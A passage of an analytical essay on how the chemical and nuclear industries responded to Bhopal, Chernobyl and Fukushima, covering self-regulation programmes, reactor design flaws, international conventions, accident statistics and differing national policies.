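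After Bhopal people feared accidents, and pollution is a poor measure of those. The same two economists studied accidents separately in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. Their method assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution made firms more likely to join but did not itself affect accidents. That is open to doubt, because a company under such pressure might well repair its valves and pipes too. When they matched members with similar non-members instead, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates favour the programme, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Members may really have learned to prevent accidents while neglecting everyday pollution.

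### What the programme did for share prices

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that Responsible Care benefited companies in another way, which may explain why they kept it even if it didn't reduce pollution. They studied 92 accidents that killed or injured someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and measured how the shares of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

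Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. The earliest figure is the least reliable because only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal, which probably means a handful of accidents. Barnett and King also tested whether the losses shrank because investors were forgetting Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change.

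Accidents at member firms did less harm to other companies once the programme existed, and non-members benefited as much as members. Barnett and King think openness is the likely reason. Members gave thousands of plant tours, worked with local officials and answered questions quickly after an accident, so investors and neighbours learned less from each new accident.

This helps explain how a programme could serve the industry without making its members cleaner. But if public relations can remove most of the harm that one company's accident does to the others, those companies have less reason to press a careless competitor to improve.

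### Audits and sanctions

King and Lenox thought that self-regulation needed sanctions from well-informed outsiders. They contrasted Responsible Care with INPO, which had fewer members and the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The chemical industry accepted part of this argument. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the findings, an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

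From 2005, members had to have outside auditors certify their management systems. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 member and non-member plants before and after this change and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect, though accidents are infrequent enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement.

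A likely reason is that the auditors check whether a company has the required management system, and a company can have one without polluting less. The penalty is also mild, since a company that fails can lose its certificate and perhaps its membership of the association, but can keep its plants open. These studies therefore provide little evidence about what audits would achieve if a regulator could act on the results.

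### Changes in India and in richer countries

India passed many laws. *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India* lists a general environmental protection act in 1986, amendments to the Factories Act in 1987, rules on hazardous waste in 1989, compulsory environmental assessments of large projects from 1994, and rules on chemical accidents in 1996. The amended Factories Act requires operators of hazardous plants to inform their workers and neighbours of the dangers. As written, this goes about as far as the American and European rules.

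India has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, though, so outsiders cannot easily compare plants. Enforcement has also been uneven. In May 2020 styrene vapour escaped from an overheated storage tank at a plastics plant in Visakhapatnam and killed about a dozen people nearby. The plant had operated for years without the environmental clearance the law required. Richer countries still have fatal releases. In April 2026 hydrogen sulphide killed two workers and injured 30 people at another company's plant in Institute during work to decommission a tank.

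Multinational companies applied some of the new caution abroad. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large chemical companies declared in the late 1980s that they had "no double standards", which at least gave governments a standard to hold them to. Responsible Care also spread. Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash found in *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* that national trade associations were more likely to adopt it if those of nearby countries had, and that importing companies passed on to overseas suppliers the expectations of their own customers and critics. But as *Voluntary Codes* notes, many countries' associations did not make it a condition of membership, and some programmes were less rigorous than Canada's.

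The United States improved its programme for cleaning up toxic waste in the same bill that contained the right-to-know law. In Bhopal, by contrast, waste that the factory had dumped in leaking ponds before the disaster contaminated the soil and groundwater. *Learning from the past to plan for the future* describes the site as still one of the worst of its kind in the world. In 2025 the state government had some 337 tonnes of stored waste burned, but this did not clean up the groundwater.

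### What became of Union Carbide

Union Carbide survived as an independent company for sixteen years after the disaster. Its share price fell, and in 1985 GAF, a much smaller chemical company, tried to take it over. Union Carbide defended itself by borrowing heavily to buy back shares and by selling profitable businesses, including its battery business. It employed nearly 100,000 people in 1984 and about 12,000 a decade later. The takeover fight probably shrank the company more than compensation did.

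The Indian government had taken over the right to represent all the victims, and in February 1989 it settled with Union Carbide for $470 million, or about $820 for each person killed or injured, by Business Standard's figures. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy Compensation*, the settlement required the government to cover any shortfall. In 2010 the government asked for more money from the companies. The Supreme Court of India refused in *Union of India v Union Carbide Corporation* (2023), and called the government grossly negligent for never taking out the insurance that the court had told it to buy.

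The company's leaders did not go to prison either. Warren Anderson, the chairman, flew to India after the disaster, and the magazine Open reports that he left after giving a personal bond of 25,000 rupees. The United States later refused to extradite him. In 2010, an Indian court convicted seven Indian managers of negligence and sentenced them to two years each.

Union Carbide sold its share of the Indian subsidiary in 1994, and Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide in 2001. Amnesty International argues that Dow should have taken on Union Carbide's liabilities along with its assets. Dow's *Government of India Curative Petition* argues that only the parties to the original judgment could properly be part of the 2010 case. Union Carbide still makes chemicals as a Dow subsidiary, so the purchase did not eliminate it as a bankruptcy might have.

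Union Carbide sold its pesticide business, including the Institute plant, to the French company Rhône-Poulenc in 1986. Bayer later took over the plant and continued to make methyl isocyanate there. In 2008 an explosion at the plant killed two workers, and federal investigators concluded that flying debris could have hit a nearby tank of the chemical. Bayer gave up making it at Institute in 2011, more than 26 years after the Bhopal disaster.

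## Chernobyl and the international agreements on nuclear safety

### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 26 April 1986, less than a year and a half after Bhopal, an RBMK reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. Only the Soviet Union built reactors of this type. The fuel in an RBMK sits in more than 1,600 vertical tubes that run through a large stack of graphite. Water flows up the tubes, boils and carries off the heat. The graphite slows the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going.

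The water also absorbs some of the neutrons. When it turns to steam it absorbs fewer, while the graphite keeps slowing the rest, so the reaction speeds up. The reactor then gets hotter and more water boils. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient (the voids are the steam bubbles). In most Western reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens as the water boils away.

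On 30 November 1975 a fuel tube failed in the first reactor at the Leningrad plant, an RBMK, releasing radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the tube. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which reprints the findings of a 1991 Soviet commission, specialists inside the nuclear ministry suspected the reactor's design. In May 1976 they called for more work on the effect of steam, and the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the reactor, wanted a faster emergency shutdown system. Nobody installed one before 1986. The people who ran the other RBMK plants never learned the real cause of the 1975 accident.

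In late 1983, engineers starting up the first reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, discovered a second fault, in the control rods. These rods contain boron, which absorbs neutrons, and operators lower them into the core to slow the reaction. A length of graphite hung beneath each rod to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly raise the reactor's power. Engineers saw the same effect that winter while starting up Chernobyl's fourth reactor, the one that later exploded.

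The chief designer told the other plants about the fault and promised to change the rods, but he did not. He also proposed a limit on how many rods operators could pull out completely, but the plants never adopted it. The IAEA found that people in the industry widely believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The news from Ignalina reached the other operators, unlike the news from Davis-Besse in the United States, but nobody with the power to change the rods did so. Until 1984 the state committee for nuclear safety belonged to the same ministry that was responsible for the reactor's design, and it was still weak afterwards.

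### The test at Chernobyl

If a nuclear plant loses outside power, its cooling pumps need another source of electricity until the diesel generators take over. Engineers at Chernobyl wanted to find out whether a turbine could supply this power while spinning to a stop. The plant had run similar tests in 1982, 1984 and 1985.

On 25 April a grid controller in Kiev asked the operators to delay reducing the power further, and the reactor ran at half power for another nine hours. When they resumed the reduction, the power fell almost to nothing. Xenon, a by-product of the reaction that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core and was holding the power down. The operators pulled out nearly all the control rods but could raise the power only to 200 megawatts of heat. They went ahead with the test at that level, although it required 700.

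At 1:23:04 the next morning, the operators shut off the steam to the turbine. The pumps slowed and more of the water boiled. Thirty-six seconds later, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods started down from the top of the core, the starting position from which they did the most harm, and fuel tubes ruptured within ten seconds. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* puts the peak power at about 100 times the reactor's rated capacity. The explosion lifted the reactor's cover, and the reactor had no strong containment building like the one at Three Mile Island.

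About 30 people died within three months of the accident. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) cites a World Health Organization estimate of some 9,000 later cancer deaths, which other researchers dispute. Fallout spread over much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected unusual radiation two days after the explosion.

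### How investigators changed their explanation

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the operators. They mentioned the effect of steam but not the fault in the rods. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found this explanation plausible and did not look for another. INSAG wrote its first report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), with the Soviet experts, so it is an "agreed report".

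Some analysts then had trouble reproducing the explosion in calculations that treated steam as the only cause. Western researchers suggested the control rods as the missing cause, and Soviet experts acknowledged the fault at a conference in 1987. In 1991 the Soviet commission concluded that the design had violated Soviet safety rules, and that the designers had known about every deficiency in the shutdown system before the accident.

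INSAG's second report, INSAG-7, withdrew several charges against the operators. No rule had forbidden them to run the reactor below 700 megawatts. They had disconnected the emergency cooling system with the chief engineer's permission, as the rules allowed. They did have too few rods in the core, but they thought the minimum was meant to keep the power evenly distributed. The equipment that calculated the number of rods in the core was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so.

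The group now put more weight on the design, the weak regulator and the failure to pass on what people had learned at Leningrad and Ignalina. It said it was "reprehensible" that such a dangerous fault had gone uncorrected for so long. But it still thought the operators had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who went to prison for his part in the accident, rejected the second report too. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that it repeated a mistaken theory about water boiling at the bottom of the core, which he had disputed since 1987.

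Other countries thus had no official account of the rods' part in the accident for over a year, and INSAG did not revise its explanation for six years. Soviet engineers, however, announced the main changes to the other RBMKs less than a month and a half after the accident, before the Vienna meeting. As the 1991 commission remarked, those changes made no sense if the operators alone had been at fault.

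### Changes to the other RBMK reactors

The World Nuclear Association and INSAG-7 list much the same modifications. INSAG had most of its information from Soviet officials and said so.

| | At the time of the accident | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent neutron absorbers | Removed as the fuel aged | 80–90 added |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2% | 2.4% |
| Control rods' worth kept in the core in steady operation | 26–30 | 43–48 |
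| Time to insert the control rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods, effective in under 2.5 seconds |

Engineers also replaced the rods with a design that leaves no column of water at the bottom, and made it harder for operators to switch off safety systems while the reactor is running.

The effect on the steam problem can be measured against β, the small share of neutrons that emerge with a delay after the fuel atoms split. These delayed neutrons give operators and machines time to react. If something adds more than β to the reactivity of a steadily running reactor (roughly, the tendency of its chain reaction to grow), the reaction can grow without them, too fast for anybody to control. In a normally operating RBMK before 1986, losing all the cooling water would have added four to five times β. After the changes it would add about β, and the fast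 shutdown system subtracts at least twice β. The void coefficient is still positive, so the modified reactors depend on this system working.

The Soviet Union completed 17 RBMKs, two of which started up after the accident. *Russia Extends Leningrad-4 Nuclear Plant Operating Licence For Five Years* (Kraev, 2026) reports that seven still run, all in Russia. The World Nuclear Association expects them to close by the mid-2030s (*Russia*). None of the modified reactors has had an accident comparable to Chernobyl. This is good evidence that the modifications helped, but it can't show how large the remaining risk is, especially since the reactors still lack Western-style containment buildings.

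Lithuania closed its two RBMK reactors at Ignalina in 2004 and 2009 because the European Union had made closing them a condition of membership.

### The conventions between governments

The fallout and the two days of silence gave governments an obvious problem to solve. The IAEA was already in place to draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was a member. The agency's director general, Hans Blix, visited Moscow on 9 May. States adopted two conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after the accident.

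The Convention on Early Notification requires a country that has a nuclear accident to immediately tell any country that the radiation might affect. The second convention sets out how a country can ask for help and how others should respond, though they can decline. Both deal with what happens after an accident, so a government could comply fully with them while running a reactor as dangerous as Chernobyl's.

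The duty to notify is also hard to enforce. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. Russia may not have been obliged to report one, because the levels in other countries were too low to endanger health. Other countries learned of Chernobyl because Sweden had radiation detectors, which work even if another government hides an accident.

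Governments took much longer to agree on preventing accidents. The IAEA's *The safety of nuclear power* (1992) states the usual position, that each country is fully responsible for its own plants and "States can only be advised". States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it took effect in 1996. The convention largely keeps to this position. It requires an independent regulator, adequate money, trained staff and regular safety assessments. Every three years, each member reports on its plants and takes questions from the other members at a joint meeting.

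The convention sets no detailed technical standards and has no penalties. Under it, a country should close a plant that it cannot make safe enough, but may consider its energy needs and the economic and social effects when choosing the date. The European Union's demand on Lithuania was much stronger, because refusing it would have kept the country out of the Union.

### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

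The companies and state bodies that run nuclear plants set up their own organisation, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in May 1989. They modelled it on INPO, the American utilities' peer-inspection body. They had the same motive as the American utilities, but on a world scale, because Chernobyl had turned people against nuclear power in countries that had never had an RBMK reactor.

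WANO shares reports of events and organises peer inspections among commercial nuclear operators worldwide. Soviet and Western engineers could now examine one another's reactors, whereas Leningrad's operators had previously been unable to get accurate information even to Chernobyl's. Like INPO, WANO keeps its findings confidential.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) reproduced the methods of the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) more easily than the pressure that made operators follow them. WANO has to deal with dozens of governments, some of which own the plants, instead of one strong regulator, and its inspections were voluntary at first. An operator that ignored WANO's advice risked embarrassment among colleagues in other countries, but its national regulator might never find out. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015)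 mentions that a chairman of WANO called the industry overconfident about risk and said that it often underreported the severity of accidents.

### The Western reply that Chernobyl was a Soviet problem

Western nuclear organisations told an anxious public that an accident like Chernobyl could not happen in their countries. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they stressed the differences between the RBMK and Western reactors and repeated the Soviet investigators' emphasis on human error.

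Much of this was true. The European Nuclear Society points out that regulators elsewhere would not have licensed the RBMK, because it was prone to power surges and lacked a full containment. An ordinary Western reactor could not have exploded in the same way. Canada's reactors also have a positive void coefficient, but it is smaller, and they have two independent fast shutdown systems. A Western operator that replaced its control rods because of Chernobyl would have wasted its money.

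The argument was much weaker for the rest of the accident. The Soviet industry had ignored earlier events, kept their causes from its operators and trusted that a dangerous combination of conditions would never occur. American companies and regulators had failed in similar ways before Three Mile Island, with a different type of reactor. The test addressed how to keep cooling a reactor after losing outside power, a problem that was not limited to the RBMK. The accident also showed how much land a large radioactive release could contaminate, whatever its cause.

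The emphasis on human error suited the Soviet designers because it drew attention away from the reactor. Western companies could also use it, by presenting the operators as typical products of the Soviet system. But the 1991 commission cites psychological research that found Chernobyl's staff no better or worse than staff at other Soviet plants. If ordinary operators could destroy a reactor, other countries had reason to ask what their own operators might do under bad instructions.

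Some Western countries looked for lessons in the accident. West Germany created a ministry for the environment and reactor safety within six weeks, and its operators later fitted filtered vents like Sweden's. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied the accident but concluded in 1989 that its rules needed no immediate change. Western reactors did differ physically from Chernobyl's, so it is hard to say how much of this response was distancing and how much was sound judgement.

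### Italy gives up nuclear power

Italy went further than any other country in western Europe. In a referendum in November 1987, large majorities voted against the government's nuclear policy. The questions concerned the choice of sites, payments to local authorities and the state utility's part in foreign projects, and none asked voters to close a plant. The government nevertheless closed all of Italy's working reactors by 1990 and abandoned a nuclear plant under construction at Montalto di Castro.

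Neighbouring France, which had received some of the same fallout, kept building reactors. Giving them up would have been much harder for France, which got about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power in 1986, while Italy got about 5%. A country or company can more easily give up a technology it hardly depends on, so an accident may drive out the small users and leave the large ones. Italy also kept importing electricity from France, so it still used some nuclear power after giving up its own reactors.

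The Soviet Union slowed its own construction programme, too. Russia has kept using the RBMKs it had, which produced just under a quarter of its nuclear electricity in 2023, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Russia*. Most countries with a large nuclear industry also kept their plants and tried to operate them more safely.

### Accidents before and after 1986

Wheatley and colleagues tried to measure whether nuclear accidents became rarer or less severe. They used published sources to compile a list of 174 events that happened between 1946 and 2014, including any unintended event at a nuclear facility that killed somebody or did at least $50,000 of damage. Their cost figures include clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and $6 million for each death. For most of the analysis they used only events that cost more than $20 million in 2013 prices, because smaller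 ones often go unreported.

They estimated the yearly number of such events per operating reactor with the model

λ(t) = exp(β₀ + β₁t)

Here λ is the expected rate in year t, and a negative β₁ means the rate is falling. These two coefficients are unrelated to the β used for delayed neutrons. The rate fell steeply during the 1970s and early 1980s. Separate curves for the periods before and after Chernobyl fitted the data better than a single curve, with a significant drop between them. The rate showed no statistically significant decline after 1986. By 2014 it was about 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor per year, or roughly one event a year worldwide.

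The severity of accidents changed earlier, around 1980, soon after Three Mile Island. The median cost of an event fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the very large accidents became relatively more common. Wheatley and colleagues describe the costs since 1980 with a Pareto distribution:

P(cost > x) = (x / 20)^−0.55

The cost x is in millions of dollars and is at least 20. By this formula, about 12% of the events cost more than $1 billion and about 0.9% cost more than $100 billion. With an exponent this small, the average cost is infinite, and a few disasters account for most of the total. Fukushima made up nearly 60% of the damage in the dataset. The distribution for 1980–89 was almost the same as for 1990–2014, so there is no sign that Chernobyl made later accidents less severe.

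Researchers used 59 events since 1980 to calculate a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Chernobyl within 27 years, but warned of "tremendous" uncertainty. They also suspect that the biggest accidents are outliers even in the distribution they used, because a reactor may get out of control once the damage passes some threshold. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) supports this suspicion, though the test loses statistical power when applied to the 20 largest events. The total amount of radioactivity released is a poor guide to harm. Three Mile Island had one of the four largest releases, but little of the most worrying material escaped.

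There are several other objections to the data:

- The researchers searched only for sources in English, and coverage varies by country and period. They think that operators may have reported more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median cost without any change in the accidents.
- They count accidents at mines, fuel factories and other facilities, but divide by the number of power reactors.
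- Costs depend on where an accident happens and how the government responds. A stricter regulator may order a longer shutdown, which makes the same fault look more severe.
- Some nuclear experts argue that past accidents are no guide at all, because every reactor is different and the industry fixes each fault after it appears. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty with people and companies that learn, and still find stable patterns.

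The last objection proves too much, since it would also prevent the industry from showing that it had improved.

WANO began work in 1989 and the Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in 1996, so neither can have caused a drop that came before them. The rate has been roughly flat since 1990. Without WANO and the convention, it might have risen as the plants aged, but these figures give no direct evidence that either reduced it.

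### What became of the plant and the Soviet state

Even the Chernobyl plant reopened after the accident. Two of its three remaining reactors were running again before the end of 1986, and the third restarted in 1987. Reactor 2 shut permanently after a fire in 1991. Ukraine closed Reactor 1 in 1996 and Reactor 3 in December 2000, after Western governments had promised money for the closure and for replacement energy.

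Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader when the accident happened, wrote in 2006 that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse, even more than his own reforms. The accident certainly damaged trust in the government, cost it a lot of money and strengthened the case for more open public debate. In Ukraine and Lithuania, protests against nuclear plants gave people a fairly safe way to oppose rule from Moscow.

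But the Soviet Union had other serious problems, including a failing economy, a sharp fall in the price of oil and national movements with much older grievances. Gorbachev also had reason to prefer an explanation that put less weight on his own decisions. Ukraine and Lithuania kept their reactors running after independence, which suggests that many of the protesters had objected more to rule from Moscow than to nuclear power. Chernobyl probably hastened the collapse, but nobody can say by how much, or whether the state would otherwise have survived.

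Even if the accident helped to destroy the Soviet state, it did not eliminate the careless actor, because Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania inherited the reactors and much of the organisation behind them survived in Russia. In August 2026 the Kursk plant was preparing to ask to run its fourth reactor, an RBMK, for five more years. The plant's director said that the reactor's chief designer and scientific supervisor were drawing up the safety case (Теляшев, 2026, *Директор Курской АЭС назвал срок продления работы 4-го энергоблока*).

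## Fukushima: lessons missed before the accident and different lessons drawn after it

By 2011 Japan had access to nearly everything the nuclear industry had built to spread the lessons of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The World Association of Nuclear Operators ran one of its regional centres from Tokyo, and the government had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Japanese engineers heard about problems at foreign plants, but the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant and its regulator changed very little in response.

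### The tsunami of March 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) plant, were running and shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so the cooling systems still needed electricity. The earthquake cut all six power lines to the plant, and the emergency diesel generators took over (Acton and Hibbs, *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, 2012).

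The tsunami arrived about 45 minutes later. The plant's licence assumed a wave of at most 3.1 metres, and TEPCO had raised the figure to 5.7 metres in its own calculations in 2002. The actual wave was about 13 metres high just before it reached land. The seawater pumps stood 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings 10 metres. The water destroyed the pumps, which carried the reactors' heat to the sea and cooled most of the generators. Of the 12 generators in service, 11 failed. Five reactors lost all alternating current, which is called a station blackout. The water also flooded the backup batteries of two reactors and the equipment for connecting power from outside.

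Workers took batteries from cars to get some instruments working again. Fuel in the first reactor began to melt three or four hours after the earthquake, and fuel in two others melted over the next three days. About 160,000 people fled, according to Yamaguchi (2026) in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive*.

### Floods and blackouts at other plants

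In December 1999 a storm surge at high tide flooded two reactors at the Blayais plant in south-western France and cut part of their power. The dikes were too low, and the rooms with emergency equipment were not watertight. French regulators concluded that the method for estimating floods was flawed, so the problem extended beyond Blayais. They ordered all 19 French nuclear stations to reassess their flood risk and waterproof their emergency equipment. The work took seven years and cost €110 million, less than €6 million per station. Belgium also reassessed its plants. A nuclear agency to which Japan belonged studied the flood. Japanese officials told Acton and Hibbs that their experts knew about it but did not rigorously re-examine Japan's own plants.

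The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 flooded seawater pumps at India's Madras nuclear plant, which shut down safely. The flood was a precursor to the Fukushima accident in the strict sense, because it disabled the same kind of pump. The IAEA responded with a project on tsunami hazards, supported mostly by Japan and the United States. Japanese experts therefore helped to improve methods that Japan had not applied at Fukushima by 2011.

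From 1988, the American regulator required every plant to withstand a station blackout for four to eight hours. Japan's 1990 safety guide covered only a "short-term" loss of power, which the industry took to mean 30 minutes or less. After the attacks of September 2001, the Americans also ordered their plants to prepare for explosions and fires that destroy large parts of a site. These measures, known as B.5.b after a section of the order, included ways to keep fuel cool without the normal equipment. One American expert told Acton and Hibbs that the US government had encouraged Japan to do something similar.

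Taiwan had two reactors of essentially the same design as two that melted down at Fukushima. The owner built them 12 metres above sea level, with emergency gas turbines at 22 metres and water reservoirs at 62 metres.

Acton and Hibbs argue that TEPCO could have prevented the disaster without predicting the size of the earthquake. Watertight rooms and a few generators on higher ground might have been enough. They admit that warning signs are easier to recognise afterwards, and some of their own evidence makes Japan look less unusual. European experts thought Fukushima Daiichi probably met the American blackout rule of 1988, and neither Germany nor France required plants to have a backup way of removing heat. If TEPCO had copied foreign practice exactly, it would have been better prepared for a flood, but it might still have lost its only way of removing heat.

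### Why Japan did not act

The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission (NAIIC), which published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* in 2012. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in the report that Japan's nuclear industry had managed to avoid absorbing the lessons of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew about B.5.b but did not pass the measures on to TEPCO. NAIIC thought the measures might have prevented the accident. A Japanese executive told Acton and Hibbs that the industry had not seen a direct connection between security and safety. This was a form of distancing, because the Japanese did not share the Americans' worry about terrorists. But a reactor that loses power needs the same pumps and generators whether a bomb or a tsunami caused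 the blackout.

Other lessons reached TEPCO but conflicted with its interests. The utilities had assured the public that nuclear power was safe, and a new precaution would have implied that the reactors had been unsafe without it. That could have helped opponents who were suing to close the reactors, and the work of adding the precaution might have kept reactors shut. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and had the same reasons not to admit a problem. It told the utilities that they did not have to consider a station blackout, then asked them to write the justification for that decision. When regulators began to favour compulsory measures against severe accidents in 2010, the utilities' lobbying association worked to delay them.

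TEPCO also had a warning from its own engineers. In 2008 they simulated a repeat of an earthquake from the year 869, and the preliminary results suggested that water could rise more than 15 metres above sea level. The company doubted the results and said it would follow them up with the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, but apparently did not. It told NISA about the results on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

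The two investigations disagree about what TEPCO and NISA believed. Acton and Hibbs think that they did nothing because they did not regard an extreme tsunami as a serious threat. NAIIC found that both had known since 2006 that water above ground level would cut all power, and it accused them of deliberate delay. Both accounts could be right, since people who know how bad an event would be can still persuade themselves that it won't happen. The difference matters for the remedy, because better information would help people who are sincerely mistaken but probably not a company that loses money by admitting a risk.

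Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including obedience and reluctance to question authority, and called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". This explanation makes it easy for other countries to conclude that they have nothing to learn from the accident. It also fits poorly with the American and Soviet histories, in which regulators and designers ignored warnings too, and even less well with the cases of two other Japanese plants.

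### Onagawa and Tokai-2

The Onagawa plant stands about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi. The same tsunami devastated the town of Onagawa, and the earthquake and tsunami cut four of the plant's five power lines, but the reactors shut down without serious damage. Before the plant was built, a civil engineer at its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, knew the local history of tsunamis and insisted on moving the site to higher ground, farther from the sea. The ground there was more than 14 metres above sea level, and the water rose to about 13 metres.

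Onagawa survived because its owner's engineer had learned from earlier disasters in villages on the same coast, not because the company had studied foreign reactors. The company could apply the lesson cheaply because it had not yet built anything. One official suggested to Acton and Hibbs that involving local staff made the company's managers more receptive, whereas TEPCO made its decisions in Tokyo.

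The owner of Tokai-2, a plant about 160 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, was still improving the plant's defences when the tsunami came. It had built a wall around two pits containing seawater pumps, but had sealed the gaps around the pipes in only one of them. Water entered the unsealed pit and disabled one diesel generator, while the sealed pit stayed dry, which saved the other two. The comparison is unusually clean because the two pits were at the same plant and faced the same flood, although the water there was much lower than at Fukushima. The owner's work also suggests that Japanese law and culture left a company free to take the precautions that TEPCO had not taken.

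### Five national responses

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity in 2010 | First response | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | About 22% | Closed eight reactors and set dates for the other nine | No working reactors since April 2023 |
| France | About 75% | Kept its reactors and ordered upgrades | Plans new reactors |
| United States | About 20% | Kept its reactors and added portable equipment | Continues to use both |
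| China | About 2% | Stopped approving new plants until October 2012 | Building more reactors than any other country |
| Japan | About 29% | Shut its reactors down | 15 reactors restarted |

In March 2011 European leaders asked for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the European Union, and Switzerland and Ukraine joined in. Operators had to work out what would happen if an earthquake or flood exceeded what the plant was designed for, and how long the fuel would stay cool without power or a way to remove heat. They had to assume these losses had occurred, however unlikely they seemed, which ruled out the argument Japanese officials had used against planning for a blackout. National regulators checked the answers, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' conclusions. The organisers published the national reports, unlike INPO and WANO, which keep their findings confidential.

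The tests found that almost every plant needed improvements, but they did not force any to close. The European Commission estimated that the improvements would cost €10–25 billion. Acton and Hibbs report that Switzerland required one plant, which relied on a river for cooling, to build a full alternative source of cooling. In France, the regulator planned about a hundred new rules, and the state-owned utility expected to spend about €10 billion on its 58 reactors, about 90 times the cost of the flood programme after Blayais. So although France had already learned a good deal about floods, it still found much to change, especially in case plants lost power and cooling together.

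Under a programme called FLEX, the American industry bought portable pumps and generators and stored them where an earthquake or flood should not destroy them all. It also set up two national depots that can send more equipment to any plant within about a day. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety of U.S. Nuclear Plants* (2014) lists FLEX among the useful actions that operators and regulators were taking. FLEX extended the approach of B.5.b to natural disasters and to accidents at several reactors at once.

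Portable equipment costs much less than rebuilding a plant, but people have to connect it, perhaps in the dark and among radioactive debris. At Fukushima Daiichi, fragments from the explosion at the first reactor destroyed a cable and a hose that workers had just laid to the second. Acton and Hibbs therefore think that emergency measures must rely on equipment at the site and that staff must practise them thoroughly. Equipment from the depots would probably have arrived too late for the first reactor, though equipment stored on the site might have helped.

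China suspended approvals for new nuclear plants within a week of the accident and inspected its working reactors and those under construction. When it resumed approvals, it required more advanced designs and allowed new plants only on the coast, leaving inland projects on hold. China's response combined safer operation with giving up one use of the technology, at least for the time being.

### Why Germany left and France stayed

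Germany's Reactor Safety Commission concluded that every German plant had a more robust electricity supply than Fukushima Daiichi. Most German reactors had at least four emergency diesel generators, plus additional ones for external events. The government nevertheless decided to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022.

Chancellor Angela Merkel argued that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not control the risk, Germany should not rely on controlling it either. She was stressing Japan's similarity to Germany, whereas Western officials had distanced themselves from Chernobyl partly because the Soviet Union ran it. They could not so easily call Japanese engineers backward. French regulators accepted the same evidence and asked which pumps and generators would fail, while Merkel's government asked whether Germany should tolerate any remaining chance of a disaster,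 a question that extra generators could not settle.

Politics made Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima much more likely. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, with the support of a large anti-nuclear movement. Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident, an unpopular move. Two weeks after the accident, her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. The accident prompted Germany to mostly return to a decision it had already made.

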